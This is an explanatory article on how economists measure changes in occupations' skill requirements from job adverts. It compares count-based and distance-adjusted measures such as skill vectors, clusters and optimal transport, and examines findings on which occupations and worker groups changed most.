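Lise and Postel-Vinay estimated that workers lose half of an unused manual skill in about two years, but take more than 16 years to lose half of an unused cognitive one. But research on particular tasks, quoted in the blog post *Forgetting*, found that people forget physical tasks more slowly than cognitive ones. *Procedural skill retention and decay*, a review of 457 research reports, found that people who stop practicing lose half of what they gained from training after about 6.5 months when measured by accuracy, and 13 months when measured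 by speed. Someone can forget a procedure in months and still keep the general ability that made it easy to learn.

The four-to-one ratio shows that the same distance can require more retraining for some skills than for others. A measure that uses one rate for all skills could therefore rank occupations wrongly if some mainly add manual skills and others mainly add cognitive ones. However, the ratio can't be used to convert distances between skills in job adverts into amounts of retraining.

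### What this means for the programmer and the batchmaker

A programmer who already knows one language can reuse most of what they learned about solving problems when they learn a second. Distance-adjusted measures correctly count the second language as less retraining than an unfamiliar skill, but they underestimate the work if they count it as almost none. This matters most for occupations that keep adding tools similar to the old ones, because the small efforts of learning new habits, software and documentation add up.

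Skill distance may understate how hard database administration is to learn for a batchmaker who has never used a database. It is a cognitive skill, and the batchmaker may need to learn more about computers first. Operating a new mixing machine could be just as far from the batchmaker's old skills but take much less time to learn, if the work is mainly manual.

Distance can also overstate how much lower-paid workers have to learn. If adverts for batchmakers began to mention teamwork or customer service, a measure based on adverts could place these skills far from mixing ingredients. But most adults have some experience of both, even if adverts for their jobs never mentioned them. A symmetric distance can therefore make retraining pressure in lower-paid occupations look too high or too low, depending on which skills employers have added.

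## How is the distance between skills measured, and how does it enter a measure of change?

Researchers usually infer how similar two skills are from how employers combine them in job adverts, and then measure how far an occupation's skills have moved. Tong and colleagues gave every skill a position in a mathematical space and compared each occupation's average position in 2010 and 2018. Other methods sort skills into groups, compare them in pairs or use written descriptions of them. A simple count is a special case in which replacing any skill with any other counts as the same amount of change.

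### Turning adverts into skill vectors

Tong and colleagues used word2vec, a machine-learning method that represents words as lists of numbers. Words that appear in similar sentences get similar lists. The researchers treated each advert as a sentence and each skill as a word. For each of 15,182 skills, the method produced a skill vector, a list of 200 numbers that gives the skill's position in the space.

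Their version of word2vec, called skip-gram, learns by prediction. It takes one skill from an advert, uses that skill's vector to predict the other skills in the advert, and adjusts the vectors to make the next predictions better. Kusner, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *From Word Embeddings To Document Distances*, give the quantity that skip-gram tries to make as large as possible. Applied to adverts, it is:

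average over all skill mentions of [sum over the neighbouring skills of log(probability of the neighbour, given the skill)]

Two skills can be close together even if no advert lists both. For example, some employers might use one accounting program and others its rival, while both groups also ask for bookkeeping and invoicing. Each program helps predict the same other skills, so the two vectors will be similar. This is useful for measuring retraining, because employers often replace a tool with a close substitute and have little reason to ask for both at once. But Tong and colleagues note that appearing together in adverts affects the distances more than indirect links like these.

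The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine distance, which depends on the angle between them:

cosine distance between u and v = 1 − (u · v) / (length of u × length of v)

The dot product u · v is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists. The distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles, which means the skills are unrelated. For example, the distance between (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 0.29.

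Each skill has one vector, learned from the adverts for all years together. Its position is therefore fixed, and an occupation moves only when its list of skills changes. This makes 2010 and 2018 easy to compare, but it misses changes in what a skill involves. "Social media" might have meant posting updates in 2010 and running paid campaigns in 2018, but that difference would not affect the score.

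### Turning skill vectors into a score for an occupation

For each occupation and year, Tong and colleagues select the core skills, by which they mean the 5% of skills that its adverts request most often. An occupation whose adverts mention 400 different skills would have 20 core skills. They then average the vectors of these skills to find the occupation's position, and compare the positions in the two years:

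occupation vector = (sum of the vectors of its core skills) / (number of core skills)

skill change = cosine distance between the occupation's vectors in 2010 and 2018

The score must be one minus the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle), although the paper describes it as "one minus the Cosine distance". Read literally, that phrase would give an unchanged occupation a score of 1. The scores run from 0.002 to 0.340, with a median of 0.027, and the researchers treat higher scores as more change. On the literal reading, the typical occupation would have become almost unrelated to what it was eight years earlier.

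A low score can represent a large change. Suppose an occupation has four core skills, all with the vector (0, 1), and replaces one of them with an unrelated skill at (1, 0). Its average moves from (0, 1) to (0.25, 0.75), a cosine distance of only 0.05, although a quarter of its skills have changed. If it had ten core skills, the same replacement would score 0.006, because each skill has less weight in the average.

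A skill either counts as core or is left out. If the share of adverts that ask for a core skill rises from 20% to 80%, the occupation's vector stays the same, but a skill that has only just entered the top 5% counts in full. To check whether this affected their findings, Tong and colleagues also tried a version that weights each skill by how often adverts mention it:

weighted occupation vector = sum over all skills of (skill's share of the occupation's skill mentions × skill's vector)

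Lower-skilled occupations, in the sense of those with fewer core skills, still changed more.

Unlike Deming and Noray's total, the vector score is not the sum of each skill's contribution. In an earlier version of their paper, Tong and colleagues estimated these contributions by leaving out one new or discarded core skill at a time and recalculating the score. The contributions add up to 0.066 for the food batchmaker, whose actual score is 0.082, and to 0.027 for the programmer, whose actual score is 0.017. The published paper appears to mix the two sets of figures. It reports the actual scores, which would mean that the batchmaker's job changed 382% more than the programmer's, but it gives the difference as 144%, which matches the sums of contributions.

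### Other ways to include distance

The simplest alternative is to sort skills into clusters and ignore any change within a cluster. In the earlier version of their paper, Tong and colleagues linked two skills if adverts combined them more often than chance would predict, and an algorithm then divided the resulting network into six clusters. These were business, engineering and physical skills, programming, clerical work, science, and health and medical care. The measure of change resembles Deming and Noray's:

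cluster change = sum over all clusters of |cluster's share of the occupation's skills in 2018 − its share in 2010|

A programmer who replaces one language with another adds nothing to this total. Across occupations, the total had a correlation of 0.76 with the vector score. But a cluster measure depends heavily on where the boundaries fall. Food preparation was in the health and medical care cluster, so a batchmaker who had to replace food skills with nursing skills might register no change. The shares also add up to one, unlike Deming and Noray's, so this formula both removes much of the effect of long skill lists and adds a rough form of distance.

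Another method compares each new skill with the most similar skill that the occupation already required:

distance of a new skill = smallest cosine distance between it and any old core skill

A researcher can then take the total, the average or the largest of these distances. Tong and colleagues used the largest, because an average could hide one very unfamiliar skill among many familiar ones. To check that a few extreme values did not produce the result, they also tried the distances ranked 5% and 10% from the top. Only new skills enter this formula, so an occupation scores zero if it drops skills without adding any. Its average vector could still move, even though its workers have nothing to learn.

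Dawson, Williams and Rizoiu (2020), in *Skill-driven Recommendations for Job Transition Pathways*, compared every skill in one set with every skill in another. They wanted to help Australian workers change occupations, and used 8 million adverts from 2012 to 2020. Their first step is to decide how important a skill is to an advert:

importance = (skill's share of the advert's skills) / (skill's share of all skill mentions in the data)

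A skill that is one of ten in an advert and makes up 1% of all mentions scores 10. If it made up 20% of all mentions, it would score 0.5, and the researchers treat anything below 1 as unimportant. This prevents very common skills, such as communication, from seeming similar to everything. They then define:

similarity of two skills = (adverts in which both are important) / (adverts in which the more common one is important)

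similarity of two sets of skills = average similarity over all pairs with one skill from each set, weighted by the skills' importance

distance from a set of skills to a new skill = 1 − similarity between the set and that skill

If mathematics is important in 400 adverts, programming in 100, and both in 90, the similarity between the two skills is 90/400, or 0.225. Dawson and colleagues get the same figure from mathematics to programming as from programming to mathematics, so their distance doesn't reflect which skill builds on the other.

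One way to decide what a worker should learn first is to multiply each skill's distance by its importance. For a cleaner who wants to become a carer for elderly or disabled people, patient hygiene is a priority because it is important and distant. Ironing and laundry are lower priorities because they are close to what cleaners already do. The same calculation could give more weight to the most important new skills in a changing occupation.

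The method needs adapting before it can measure change, because an unchanged occupation does not get a distance of zero. Suppose an occupation has two equally important skills with a similarity of 0.2. Each skill has a similarity of 1 with itself, so the average similarity over the four pairs is 0.6 and the occupation's distance from itself is 0.4. Dawson and colleagues point out that they measure whether skills are complementary, not whether one can replace the other. Two rival accounting programs that never appear in the same advert would have a similarity of zero, whereas word2vec could place them close together.

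Labour economists have often used factor analysis, which summarises many skills or job characteristics as a few underlying factors, such as manual and cognitive ability. Each occupation gets a score on each factor, and one way to measure change is the straight-line distance between its scores in two years:

factor distance = square root of [sum over all factors of (score in 2018 − score in 2010)²]

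Tong and colleagues object that this does not show how close two factors are, or how close two skills are within the same factor. But the distances between occupations that they calculated this way agreed strongly with those calculated from skill vectors.

A language model can estimate similarity from what skills involve instead of from which skills employers request together. Kim, Ahn and Park (2023), in *Labor Space*, took Google's language model BERT and trained it further on written descriptions of skills, occupations, industries and firms. The model turns each word of a description into 768 numbers, and the average gives the position of whatever the text describes:

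skill vector = (sum of the vectors of the words in its description) / (number of words)

A researcher could use these vectors instead of those from adverts without changing the rest of Tong and colleagues' method. But the model covers only 307 broad skills, probably too few to distinguish one programming language from another.

Tong and colleagues found that the distances in their space were consistent with those in Kim and colleagues' Labor Space. This suggests that the adverts didn't badly distort the distances, even though they over-represent some occupations. But Kim and colleagues also trained their model to place skills near the occupations that use them, so both sets of distances partly reflect which skills jobs combine. Their agreement doesn't show that nearby skills are easier to learn.

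### What a count assumes

A single formula can cover both counts and distances. It measures the change in an occupation as the smallest total distance needed to turn its old skills into its new ones. Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem, and Kusner and colleagues used it to compare documents by the smallest total distance needed to turn the words of one into the words of the other.

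Let p(i) be skill i's share of all the skill mentions in an occupation's adverts in the first year, and q(i) its share in the second. These shares add up to 1 in each year, whereas Deming and Noray's skill shares add up to the average number of skills per advert. Let T(i, j) be the amount of skill i that turns into skill j, and c(i, j) the cost per unit of doing so. Then:

price of change = smallest possible value of [sum over all i and j of T(i, j) × c(i, j)]

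The amounts sent from each old skill i, including any amount that stays there, must add up to p(i), and the amounts that arrive at each new skill j must add up to q(j).

Now suppose that keeping a skill costs nothing and replacing it with any other skill costs 1. The cheapest plan keeps as much as possible, which for each skill is the smaller of its two shares. Everything else has to move, so:

price = 1 − sum over all skills of min(p(i), q(i))

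The smaller of two numbers equals half their sum minus half the gap between them. Since each year's shares add up to 1, the price becomes:

price = ½ × sum over all skills of |q(i) − p(i)|

When each replacement of one skill by another counts as 1, the total is half the summed share change, because that sum includes every replacement twice, once as a fall and once as a rise. Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2021), in *Re-evaluating Word Mover's Distance*, prove an equivalent result in which each replacement counts as 2, which gives the full sum. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) counts each replacement as 1 but leaves out the half. The half is needed because if an occupation swaps its only skill for another, the total is 1 but the share changes add up to 2.

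Adding up share changes therefore amounts to assuming that all skills are equally far apart. Deming and Noray did not derive their measure this way, but the link follows from the standard definitions. Suppose the average advert lists the same number of skills in both years, and every skill is one unit from every other. Their total is then exactly twice that number multiplied by the minimum distance needed to turn the first year's skill mix into the second's, so long skill lists can raise it.

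If each replacement is weighted by the distance between the two skills, the same formula gives a distance-adjusted measure. For the imaginary programming job whose adverts shifted from Flash to Python, the measure is 0.26 when every replacement has a weight of 1, and it would be the same if the new skill were phlebotomy. If Flash, JavaScript and Python are each 0.1 from one another, communication is 0.8 from each of them, and phlebotomy is 0.9 from everything else, the measure falls to 0.04 with Python but only to 0.23 with phlebotomy.

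The formula also works with clusters. If the distance between two skills is 0 within a cluster and 1 between clusters, the formula gives half the cluster change. The nearest-skill method drops one of the rules, so every new skill can draw on the closest old skill, even if several new skills draw on the same one. Kusner and colleagues show that this never gives a larger total than the full transport plan. They prove that the distance between two averages, in which movements in opposite directions can cancel out, is never larger either, but their proof covers straight-line distance, not cosine distance.

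The full transport plan is not always the best model of learning, because workers don't use up an old skill by building on it. Suppose a job used to require JavaScript and filing and now requires Python and Ruby, each at a distance of 0.1 from JavaScript and 0.9 from filing. The average distance from each new skill to the nearest old one is 0.1. A transport plan has to match filing with one of the new languages, which raises the average distance to 0.5. The lower figure is more realistic, since knowing JavaScript helps with both languages.

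Ignoring the similarity between skills can make almost all occupations look equally different. *Job Posting-Enriched Knowledge Graph for Skills-based Matching* (2021) measures the distance between two occupations by dividing the number of skills they share by the number that appear in either list, then subtracting the result from one. Over 99% of the distances were between 0.8 and 1.

Using distances can give much the same result as counting. Sato and colleagues compared documents using vectors of 300 numbers and found that the transport distances closely resembled those from simple word counts. They also found that most of the advantage Kusner and colleagues had reported for transport arose because the original comparison adjusted for document length when using transport but not when using counts. A comparison of skill measures could go wrong in the same way if only the distance-adjusted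 measure allows for the length of skill lists.

Transport is slow to compute when there are many categories. Sahasrabuddhe and Lambiotte (2026), in *Parametric and structure-aware information theory for multi-scale analysis of composition*, offer a faster family of measures that use a table of similarities, from 0 for wholly distinct categories to 1 for identical ones. For skills, one of them would be:

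change = sum over all i and j of [q(i) − p(i)] × similarity(i, j) × [q(j) − p(j)]

If every pair of different skills has a similarity of 0, the measure is the sum of the squared share changes, which is also count-based. Otherwise, a shift between similar skills contributes less. Sahasrabuddhe and Lambiotte tested their approach on the mix of occupations across England and Wales, and the regions they found depended on how they defined similarity. The choice of distance measure can therefore affect the findings as much as the decision to include distance at all.

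### Two jobs, two rankings

Imagine two jobs in which every listed skill is equally important. Job A lists ten skills and replaces four of them, each with a new skill at a distance of 0.1 from the old one. Job B lists four skills and replaces one with a new skill at a distance of 0.9. In both jobs, each new skill is closer to the skill it replaces than to any other old skill.

| Measure | Job A | Job B | Higher |
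|---|---|---|---|
| Number of new skills | 4 | 1 | A |
| Share of skills replaced | 4/10 = 40% | 1/4 = 25% | A |
| Total distance | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | B |
| Largest distance | 0.1 | 0.9 | B |
| Transport price | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 | B |

The share of skills replaced equals the transport distance when every replacement counts as a distance of 1. Adjusting for the length of the skill lists reduces the ratio of job A's score to job B's from 4:1 to 1.6:1, but job B scores higher only when the measure includes the distance between skills. The table omits the averaged-vector score because it also depends on where the unchanged skills lie.

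The distance at which job B's new skill ranks it above job A depends on whether the measure adjusts for the length of the skill list. By total distance, which does not adjust, job B ranks higher only if its new skill is more than 0.4 away. By transport distance, which does, the threshold is 0.16. If the new skill were 0.3 away, job A would have the higher total and job B the higher transport distance. The total better reflects how much a worker has to learn, while transport distance better reflects how much of the job has changed.

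If each new skill adds a fixed number of training hours, job A can again require more retraining than job B. At 10 hours per new skill plus 100 hours per unit of distance, job A requires 80 hours and job B requires 100. If the fixed amount rises to 20 hours per skill, job A requires 120 hours and job B requires 110.

The ranking by total distance can even depend on which standard distance the researcher uses. Kusner and colleagues used the straight-line distance between vectors, while *WMDecompose* (2021) recommends cosine distance as a better guide to the similarity of words. For vectors of length one, the two are related by a simple formula:

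straight-line distance = square root of (2 × cosine distance)

A cosine distance of 0.1 becomes 0.45, and 0.9 becomes 1.34. Job B's new skill is now three times as far away as each of job A's, instead of nine times, so job A again has the higher total, 1.79 compared with 1.34. Both measures always rank two skills in the same order of closeness, so choosing between the measures requires finding out how much longer people take to learn the more distant skill.

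## Which occupations change most once distance is included?

Tong and colleagues measured how far each occupation's average skill vector moved between 2010 and 2018, and found that farming, construction and transport jobs changed most, while management, business and computing jobs changed least. Deming and Noray instead added up changes in skill shares, which put web developers at the top and bus and truck drivers at the bottom.

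Of the 721 occupations, the one that changed most scored about 12 times as high as the median. Tong and colleagues ranked 22 broad groups by the median score of their occupations, so a group near the top can still contain occupations that hardly changed.

### The two example jobs

The programmer and the food batchmaker swap places when the measure includes distance:

| Measure | Computer programmer | Food batchmaker | Higher score |
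|---|---|---|---|
| Summed share changes | 7.453 | 2.708 | Programmer, by 2.8 to 1 |
| Distance between average vectors | 0.017 | 0.082 | Batchmaker, by 4.8 to 1 |

The published paper's figure of "144% more" for the batchmaker appears to come from the summed contributions of individual skills in the 2023 preprint, not from these scores.

Programmers gained many new core skills, almost all of them close to ones they already had. Batchmakers gained fewer, but these were typically further from their existing skills. The distance score for programmers is below the median for all occupations, and the score for batchmakers is three times the median.

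Tong and colleagues seem to have reproduced the count-based measure well. Their scores, calculated from 2007 and 2019 adverts, correlated at 0.87 with Deming and Noray's published scores. Some difference was likely, because Tong and colleagues had only five months of adverts from 2019, compared with Deming and Noray's ten, and could not select employers in the same way.

The batchmaker also ranks higher when the measure counts only shifts between skill clusters, so the reversal does not depend on averaging vectors. But the two jobs were chosen to illustrate the contrast, so they can't show how common such reversals are.

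### Fewer skills, lower pay or less education

According to a University of Chicago summary, jobs with fewer skill requirements, lower wages and less education changed most. The change is linked to all three, but only the link with skill requirements is strong. The first two columns of figures below come from Tong and colleagues, and the other two are calculated from the correlations.

| Characteristic of the occupation | Correlation with skill change | 95% confidence interval | Variation accounted for | Chance that the lower of two occupations changed more |
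|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of core skills (log) | −0.66 | −0.71 to −0.62 | 44% | 73% |
| Median pay (log) | −0.13 | −0.20 to −0.05 | 2% | 54% |
| Years of education required | about −0.18 | −0.25 to −0.11 | 3% | 56% |

If you picked two occupations at random, the one with fewer core skills would have changed more about 73% of the time, but the one with lower pay only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance (last column). These percentages are rough because they assume that the figures follow a normal distribution.

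Poor pay data probably don't explain the weak link. Only 17% of the adverts in the preprint stated a salary, but the resulting estimates of median pay correlated at above 0.8 with official figures. If the official figures are right and the errors are random, better data would strengthen the link only from a correlation of −0.13 to about −0.15.

In regressions that give more weight to occupations with more adverts, an occupation with half as many core skills as another scores about 0.008 higher, and one with half the pay scores about 0.004 higher. The 0.004 difference is small compared with the median score of 0.027, given how different two jobs usually are when one pays twice as much as the other.

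Occupations that require a master's degree or doctorate changed more than those that require a bachelor's, but both changed much less than those that require an associate's degree or a high-school diploma. The same pattern appears across O\*NET's five "job zones", which also take account of experience and on-the-job training. Change falls from the first zone to the fourth, then rises in the fifth, which requires the most preparation. Because the relationship is not a straight line, a correlation, which measures only how well a straight line fits, slightly understates how much education matters below graduate level.

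The claim that lower-skilled occupations change more is therefore well supported if "lower-skilled" means having a short skill list. If it means badly paid, the tendency is weak, and many badly paid occupations changed less than many well-paid ones. The link with short skill lists also needs the most scrutiny, because replacing one skill shifts an average over few skills more than an average over many.

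### Steffen's thesis

Like Tong and colleagues, Steffen (2020) found more change in lower-paid work. In *Occupational Change*, an MIT master's thesis that also used Burning Glass adverts from 2010 to 2018, low- and medium-wage occupations changed more than high-wage ones.

Steffen used the company's grouping of about 16,000 skills into 658 clusters, so an advert that mentioned both AWS and Azure, two rival cloud services, counted once under cloud computing. This was meant to limit the effect of employers filling adverts with fashionable words. Steffen then calculated each cluster's share of all skill mentions in an occupation and compared the lists of shares for the two years, using the cosine of the angle between them. The thesis calls this "cosine distance", but it explains that 1 means perfect alignment, so the measure is a similarity, and subtracting it from 1 gives the amount of change.

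Both studies use the angle between two vectors, but skills can be near or far from one another in Tong and colleagues' space, while Steffen gives every cluster of skills its own axis, at right angles to all the others. Replacing one scripting language with another doesn't change Steffen's measure, because both belong to the same cluster. C++ and Java are in different clusters, so replacing C++ with Java counts as much as replacing it with forestry. Steffen's measure is therefore count-based, but it uses clusters instead of individual skills.

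The score also depends on how many clusters an occupation draws on. Replacing one cluster gives a score of 0.1 if the occupation divides its skill mentions equally between ten clusters, or 0.5 if it divides them equally between two. Steffen reports that the 30 most relevant clusters made up about 66% of the skill mentions for lumberjacks but 12% for data scientists, so a change in one leading cluster would usually affect the lumberjacks' score more.

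Lumberjacks had one of the largest changes in the thesis, with a similarity of 0.37 between the two years. In adverts, employers asked for landscaping and, increasingly, agronomy and farming. Steffen had not expected this and did not claim to know the reason, but acknowledged that some shifts may reflect a new word for an old skill.

The evidence on wages comes mainly from a plot of similarity against wage level. In regressions that also included an occupation's total wage bill and how suitable its tasks were for machine learning, wages were mostly not statistically significant. In one version, similarity was 0.02 higher for medium-wage occupations than for low-wage ones, but the difference shrank to 0.01 and lost significance when Steffen also controlled for the kinds of skill. The other variables could explain why low-wage occupations changed more, so the regressions are compatible with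 the plot. They also fit the weak correlation with pay that Tong and colleagues found.

The clearest result was that occupations more suitable for machine learning changed more. Steffen used this suitability as a sign of routine work, and concluded that automation of routine tasks explained the pattern better than a general shift in favour of skilled workers.

*Occupational Skill Compositions and the Values of Skills* (Steffen), a later version, extended the data to 2020 and reached the same conclusion about low- and medium-wage occupations. It counts 200 million adverts, while the thesis gives about 600 million for a shorter period, which is probably too high. The work became the first essay of a doctoral dissertation (Steffen, 2022), which Tong and colleagues cite among studies that treat skills as largely independent.

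Steffen also found more change in lower-paid occupations, but without using any graded distance between skills. Merging similar skills into clusters and using shares that add up to one were enough to produce this pattern, at least for pay. Graded distance may therefore explain less of the difference from Deming and Noray's ranking than the batchmaker example suggests.

### Are the jobs becoming more demanding?

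An occupation can get a large score without becoming harder. Its average vector moves when employers add demanding skills, drop them, or replace one simple skill with another. The lumberjacks' large shift towards farming, for example, did not necessarily make the job harder.

To test whether the change was upskilling, Tong and colleagues divided occupations into higher-skilled and lower-skilled groups in three ways. They split them in half by number of core skills, in half by pay, and by whether they required a college degree. They then matched each occupation with its nearest neighbour in the other group and averaged the distances. If lower-skilled jobs were taking on the skills of higher-skilled ones, the average should have fallen between 2010 and 2018. It fell in all three cases. In the published paper, the fall is between 0.020 and 0.025, almost as large as the median occupation's total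 change.

The two groups became more alike, but the distance between them doesn't show which group moved towards the other. Higher-skilled occupations could have moved towards lower-skilled ones, for example if more adverts for managers listed customer service. Lower-skilled occupations probably account for most of the convergence, since they moved further overall, but it is less certain which skills they gained. If adverts of every kind began to list communication and Microsoft Office, occupations would become more alike without batchmakers having to learn much of what managers know.

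The skills themselves are more informative. In the preprint, Tong and colleagues reduced the skill space to 210 basic components, or "skill atoms", and tracked which ones each occupation moved towards. Two people used the 25 skills closest to each atom to label it as mainly about dealing with people or mainly about working with machines. More of the machine atoms became important, and more of the human ones declined. Power plant operators took on environmental auditing, according to the published paper.

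Another example is harder to believe. The component that grew most for casino card dealers was big data processing, and the one that declined most was knowledge of the hospitality industry. Dealers have little obvious reason to process data, even though casinos collect a lot of it. A batch of adverts with the wrong occupation code could produce the same result, much as the abbreviation "PA" once caused jobs in Pennsylvania to be classified as jobs for physician assistants.

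Tong and colleagues also found that the average skill change from one year to the next had a correlation of 0.95 with the unemployment rate between 2010 and 2018. They take this as a sign that employers ask for more in a slump. But the correlation uses only eight pairs of years, during which unemployment was falling. Anything else that declined steadily over the same period would also correlate highly with unemployment, including random error in the skill lists, which would shrink as the number of adverts grew.

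*Structurally Conditioned Diffusion Reproduces Skills-Based Stratification* (Cantillan and Bucca, 2026) used different data and found a pattern that is hard to reconcile with convergence. The data were O\*NET's ratings of 161 skills, abilities and types of knowledge in 873 occupations. Cantillan and Bucca identified about 17.3 million cases where one occupation specialised in a skill in 2015 and another did not, and checked whether the second specialised in it by 2024.

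| Kind of skill | Second occupation better paid | Second occupation worse paid |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive and social | 20.7% | 14.9% |
| Sensory and physical | 10.3% | 19.5% |

Better-paid occupations were more likely to add cognitive and social skills, and worse-paid ones to add physical skills. Alone, this pattern would move the two kinds of occupation apart. Cantillan and Bucca describe their results as in "productive tension" with those of Tong and colleagues. In their view, job adverts show what employers would like, while O\*NET shows which requirements become part of an occupation.

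Another explanation is more technical. Cantillan and Bucca count an occupation as specialising in a skill if the skill is more important there than in the average occupation. If batchmakers' need for computing grew exactly in line with the average, they would have more to learn but would not cross that threshold. Tong and colleagues' measure could record the change, because it compares each occupation with its own past. The study periods also overlap for only three years, and O\*NET's 161 items are too broad to show the arrival of a particular kind of software.

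Both studies can therefore be right about what they measured. But Cantillan and Bucca's results weaken the assumption that a large score for a low-paid occupation means a move towards better-paid work.

### Small employers and small places

On average, the same occupation changed more in small firms than in large ones. Tong and colleagues counted an employer as large if it posted more than ten adverts a year in both 2010 and 2018, which put it in the top 10% of employers. They built separate skill vectors for large and small employers in 556 occupations. An occupation's score averaged about 0.03 higher among small employers, a difference as large as the median occupation's change.

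The same comparison was repeated for commuting zones, areas where people tend to both live and work. The 10% of zones with the most adverts counted as large markets. Across 625 occupations, scores were again about 0.03 higher in the small markets. A map of the results shows more change in rural regions than in cities and the densely populated coastal states.

Tong and colleagues explain both findings as smaller employers and markets catching up with larger ones. In 2010, small and large employers wanted noticeably different skills for the same job. By 2018, the distance between their skill lists had shrunk by about 0.035, and the distance between small and large markets by about 0.018. On this account, large firms in big cities adopt new skills in small steps, and the rest later make the same changes in larger steps. A bakery chain might add one function at a time to its stock system over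 many years, while a small bakery goes straight from paper to software.

Chance could produce some of the same pattern, because random differences exaggerate change where there are few adverts. Small employers post few adverts each, and small markets have few by definition. Random differences would also exaggerate the gap between the lists of small and large employers, more so in 2010 than in 2018 because there were fewer adverts in 2010. Steffen's thesis reports that the yearly number of adverts more than doubled over the period.

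Tong and colleagues also followed the same occupation at the same firm in the same commuting zone, which rules out a different set of employers as the cause of the change. Larger firms and markets still changed less in these 4,497 cases. But chance could still explain this pattern, because the firms with the fewest adverts have the least reliable lists. Comparing equal numbers of adverts from small and large employers would help separate the two explanations.

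Size is also a poor guide to skill change at any particular employer. In further regressions covering 13,141 combinations of firm and place, including occupations that appeared or disappeared, firm size accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in skill change and market size for about 0.2%. Another reason for caution is that the gap between large and small employers fell from 0.027 to 0.006 when the preprint used all skills, weighted by how often adverts mentioned them.

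The University of Chicago's summary also maps automation risk, combining job adverts from two months of 2018 with scores for how easily computers could take over each occupation. Smaller labour markets had slightly higher risk, with a correlation of −0.11 between risk and the logarithm of market size. The scores come from experts' judgements about 70 occupations, which a model extended to 702, so they do not show whether skill requirements had changed in those places.

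Workers in a small town may also be able to avoid retraining by moving to a place where employers still want their existing skills, an option the scores leave out. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that moving has drawbacks, such as the expense of housing and the loss of support from friends and family.

### Women, men and racial groups

Women faced more skill change than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian workers faced more than white workers, according to the published paper. Tong and colleagues had no data on how much any of these workers had to learn. They combined the scores for 226 occupations with official figures on who worked in them in 2018:

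group's skill change = sum over all occupations of (share of the group's workers in the occupation × occupation's skill change)

Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another work in occupations that score 0.08, and everyone else works in occupations that score 0.02. The first group's average is 0.038 and the second's is 0.026. The whole difference comes from which jobs people hold, because everyone in an occupation gets the same score. A Black programmer and a white programmer count as facing the same change, even if one works for a small firm and the other for a large one.

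Tong and colleagues attribute this to women, Black workers and Hispanic workers being more likely to be in occupations that require less than a college education. That does not seem to explain the result for Asian workers, whom the paper groups with white workers as less concentrated in such occupations. The result for women is also a little surprising, because construction and transport employ mostly men. Other occupations must outweigh these, or the 226 occupations may include too few of the most changed construction and transport jobs.

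In the 2023 preprint, Tong and colleagues reported the highest pressure for a different group, nonwhite men in low-skilled jobs, by which they meant occupations with few skills. They sorted occupations into five levels by number of skills, then averaged the change at each level across occupations where a particular group was over-represented.

Both findings can be true because they measure different things. An occupation that employs an unusually high share of nonwhite men might change a great deal, even though most men work in jobs that change less. The preprint's method identifies the kinds of job that both change a lot and employ a high share of a particular group, while the published method gives the average change for everyone in the group. The preprint's method is more useful for deciding which occupations need training programmes, but comparing women with men as a whole requires the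 published one.

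## Is the new ranking caused by distance or by the way the measure is built?

Both distance and the way the measure is built probably contribute to the new ranking, but the checks Tong and colleagues ran cannot show how much each contributes. Their score differs from Deming and Noray's in two ways. It includes the distance between skills, and it uses an average instead of a sum, which removes the advantage that a sum gives to long skill lists.

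Normalisation, which means dividing total change by the number of skills an occupation lists, can reverse a ranking even if the measure doesn't include distance. Suppose one occupation replaces 8 of its 40 skills and another replaces 2 of its 5. The first has four times as many new skills, but it has replaced only 20% of its list, compared with 40% for the second.

Tong and colleagues object that count-based measures favour occupations that list many skills and ignore how similar the skills are. Whether dividing by the length of the list improves a measure of retraining pressure depends on why some lists are longer. If the work really requires 40 skills and eight are new, a worker has eight skills to learn, and dividing by 40 hides this. If employers just describe the work in finer detail, for example by naming every software program, the division corrects for it.

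Normalisation, which divides each score by the number of skills per advert, might alone reverse the order of the two example jobs. The programmer's summed share changes were about 2.8 times the food batchmaker's, so the batchmaker ranks first if programmers' adverts list more than about 2.8 times as many skills as batchmakers' adverts.

A gap of that size is plausible. In *Are Occupations “Bundles of Skills”?*, Labussière and Bol (2026) found a median of six skills in Lightcast's 2019 British adverts for managers and two in those for machine operators. More extreme cases would be harder to reverse. Web developers scored six times as high as bus drivers in Deming and Noray's ranking, so web developers' adverts would have to list more than six times as many skills as bus drivers' adverts to reverse the order.

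The cluster measures used by Tong and colleagues and by Steffen normalise but don't use graded distances, so they are consistent with normalisation playing a large role.

### How averaging favours short lists

Besides adjusting for the length of a skill list, averaging can give a short list a higher score than a long one, even when both have the same share of their skills replaced by equally distant ones. This follows from the formula for an average, not from data on occupations.

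Suppose an occupation has m core skills and replaces a share r of them, so r × m skills change. Each replacement shifts one skill vector by a length d. The average skill vector moves by the sum of these shifts divided by m.

If the shifts point in unrelated directions, they are at right angles to one another, and their squared lengths add up. The sum of the shifts then has a squared length of r × m × d². Dividing the sum by m divides its squared length by m², so:

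squared movement of the average = r × d² / m

If two occupations have the same share of new skills and the same skill distance, one with 5 skills therefore has eight times the squared movement of one with 40. This is because the many small shifts in the longer list partly cancel out.

If all the shifts point the same way, nothing cancels. The average moves by r × d, and the length of the list no longer matters. Real occupations probably lie somewhere in between. If c is the average cosine of the angle between two shifts, then:

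squared movement = r × d² × [(1 − c) / m + r × c]

The table gives the results when 40% of skills change and each shift has a length of 1.

| Average cosine between shifts | Squared movement, 5 skills | Squared movement, 40 skills | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated directions) | 0.080 | 0.010 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.088 | 0.025 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.085 | 1.4 |
| 1 (same direction) | 0.160 | 0.160 | 1.0 |

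If the shifts are even slightly similar in direction, a short list loses much of its advantage. For example, if a factory introduces a computer system and its batchmakers need spreadsheets, databases and stock-control software all at once, their skills shift in similar directions, and averaging exaggerates the change much less.

The score is a cosine distance, however, so it depends on how far the average turns, not how far it moves. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so a long list of varied skills has a short average vector, and a small movement turns a short vector a long way. This offsets some of the advantage of short lists. If every skill, old or new, is at the same cosine distance D from every other, the score is:

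score = r × D / [D + m × (1 − D)]

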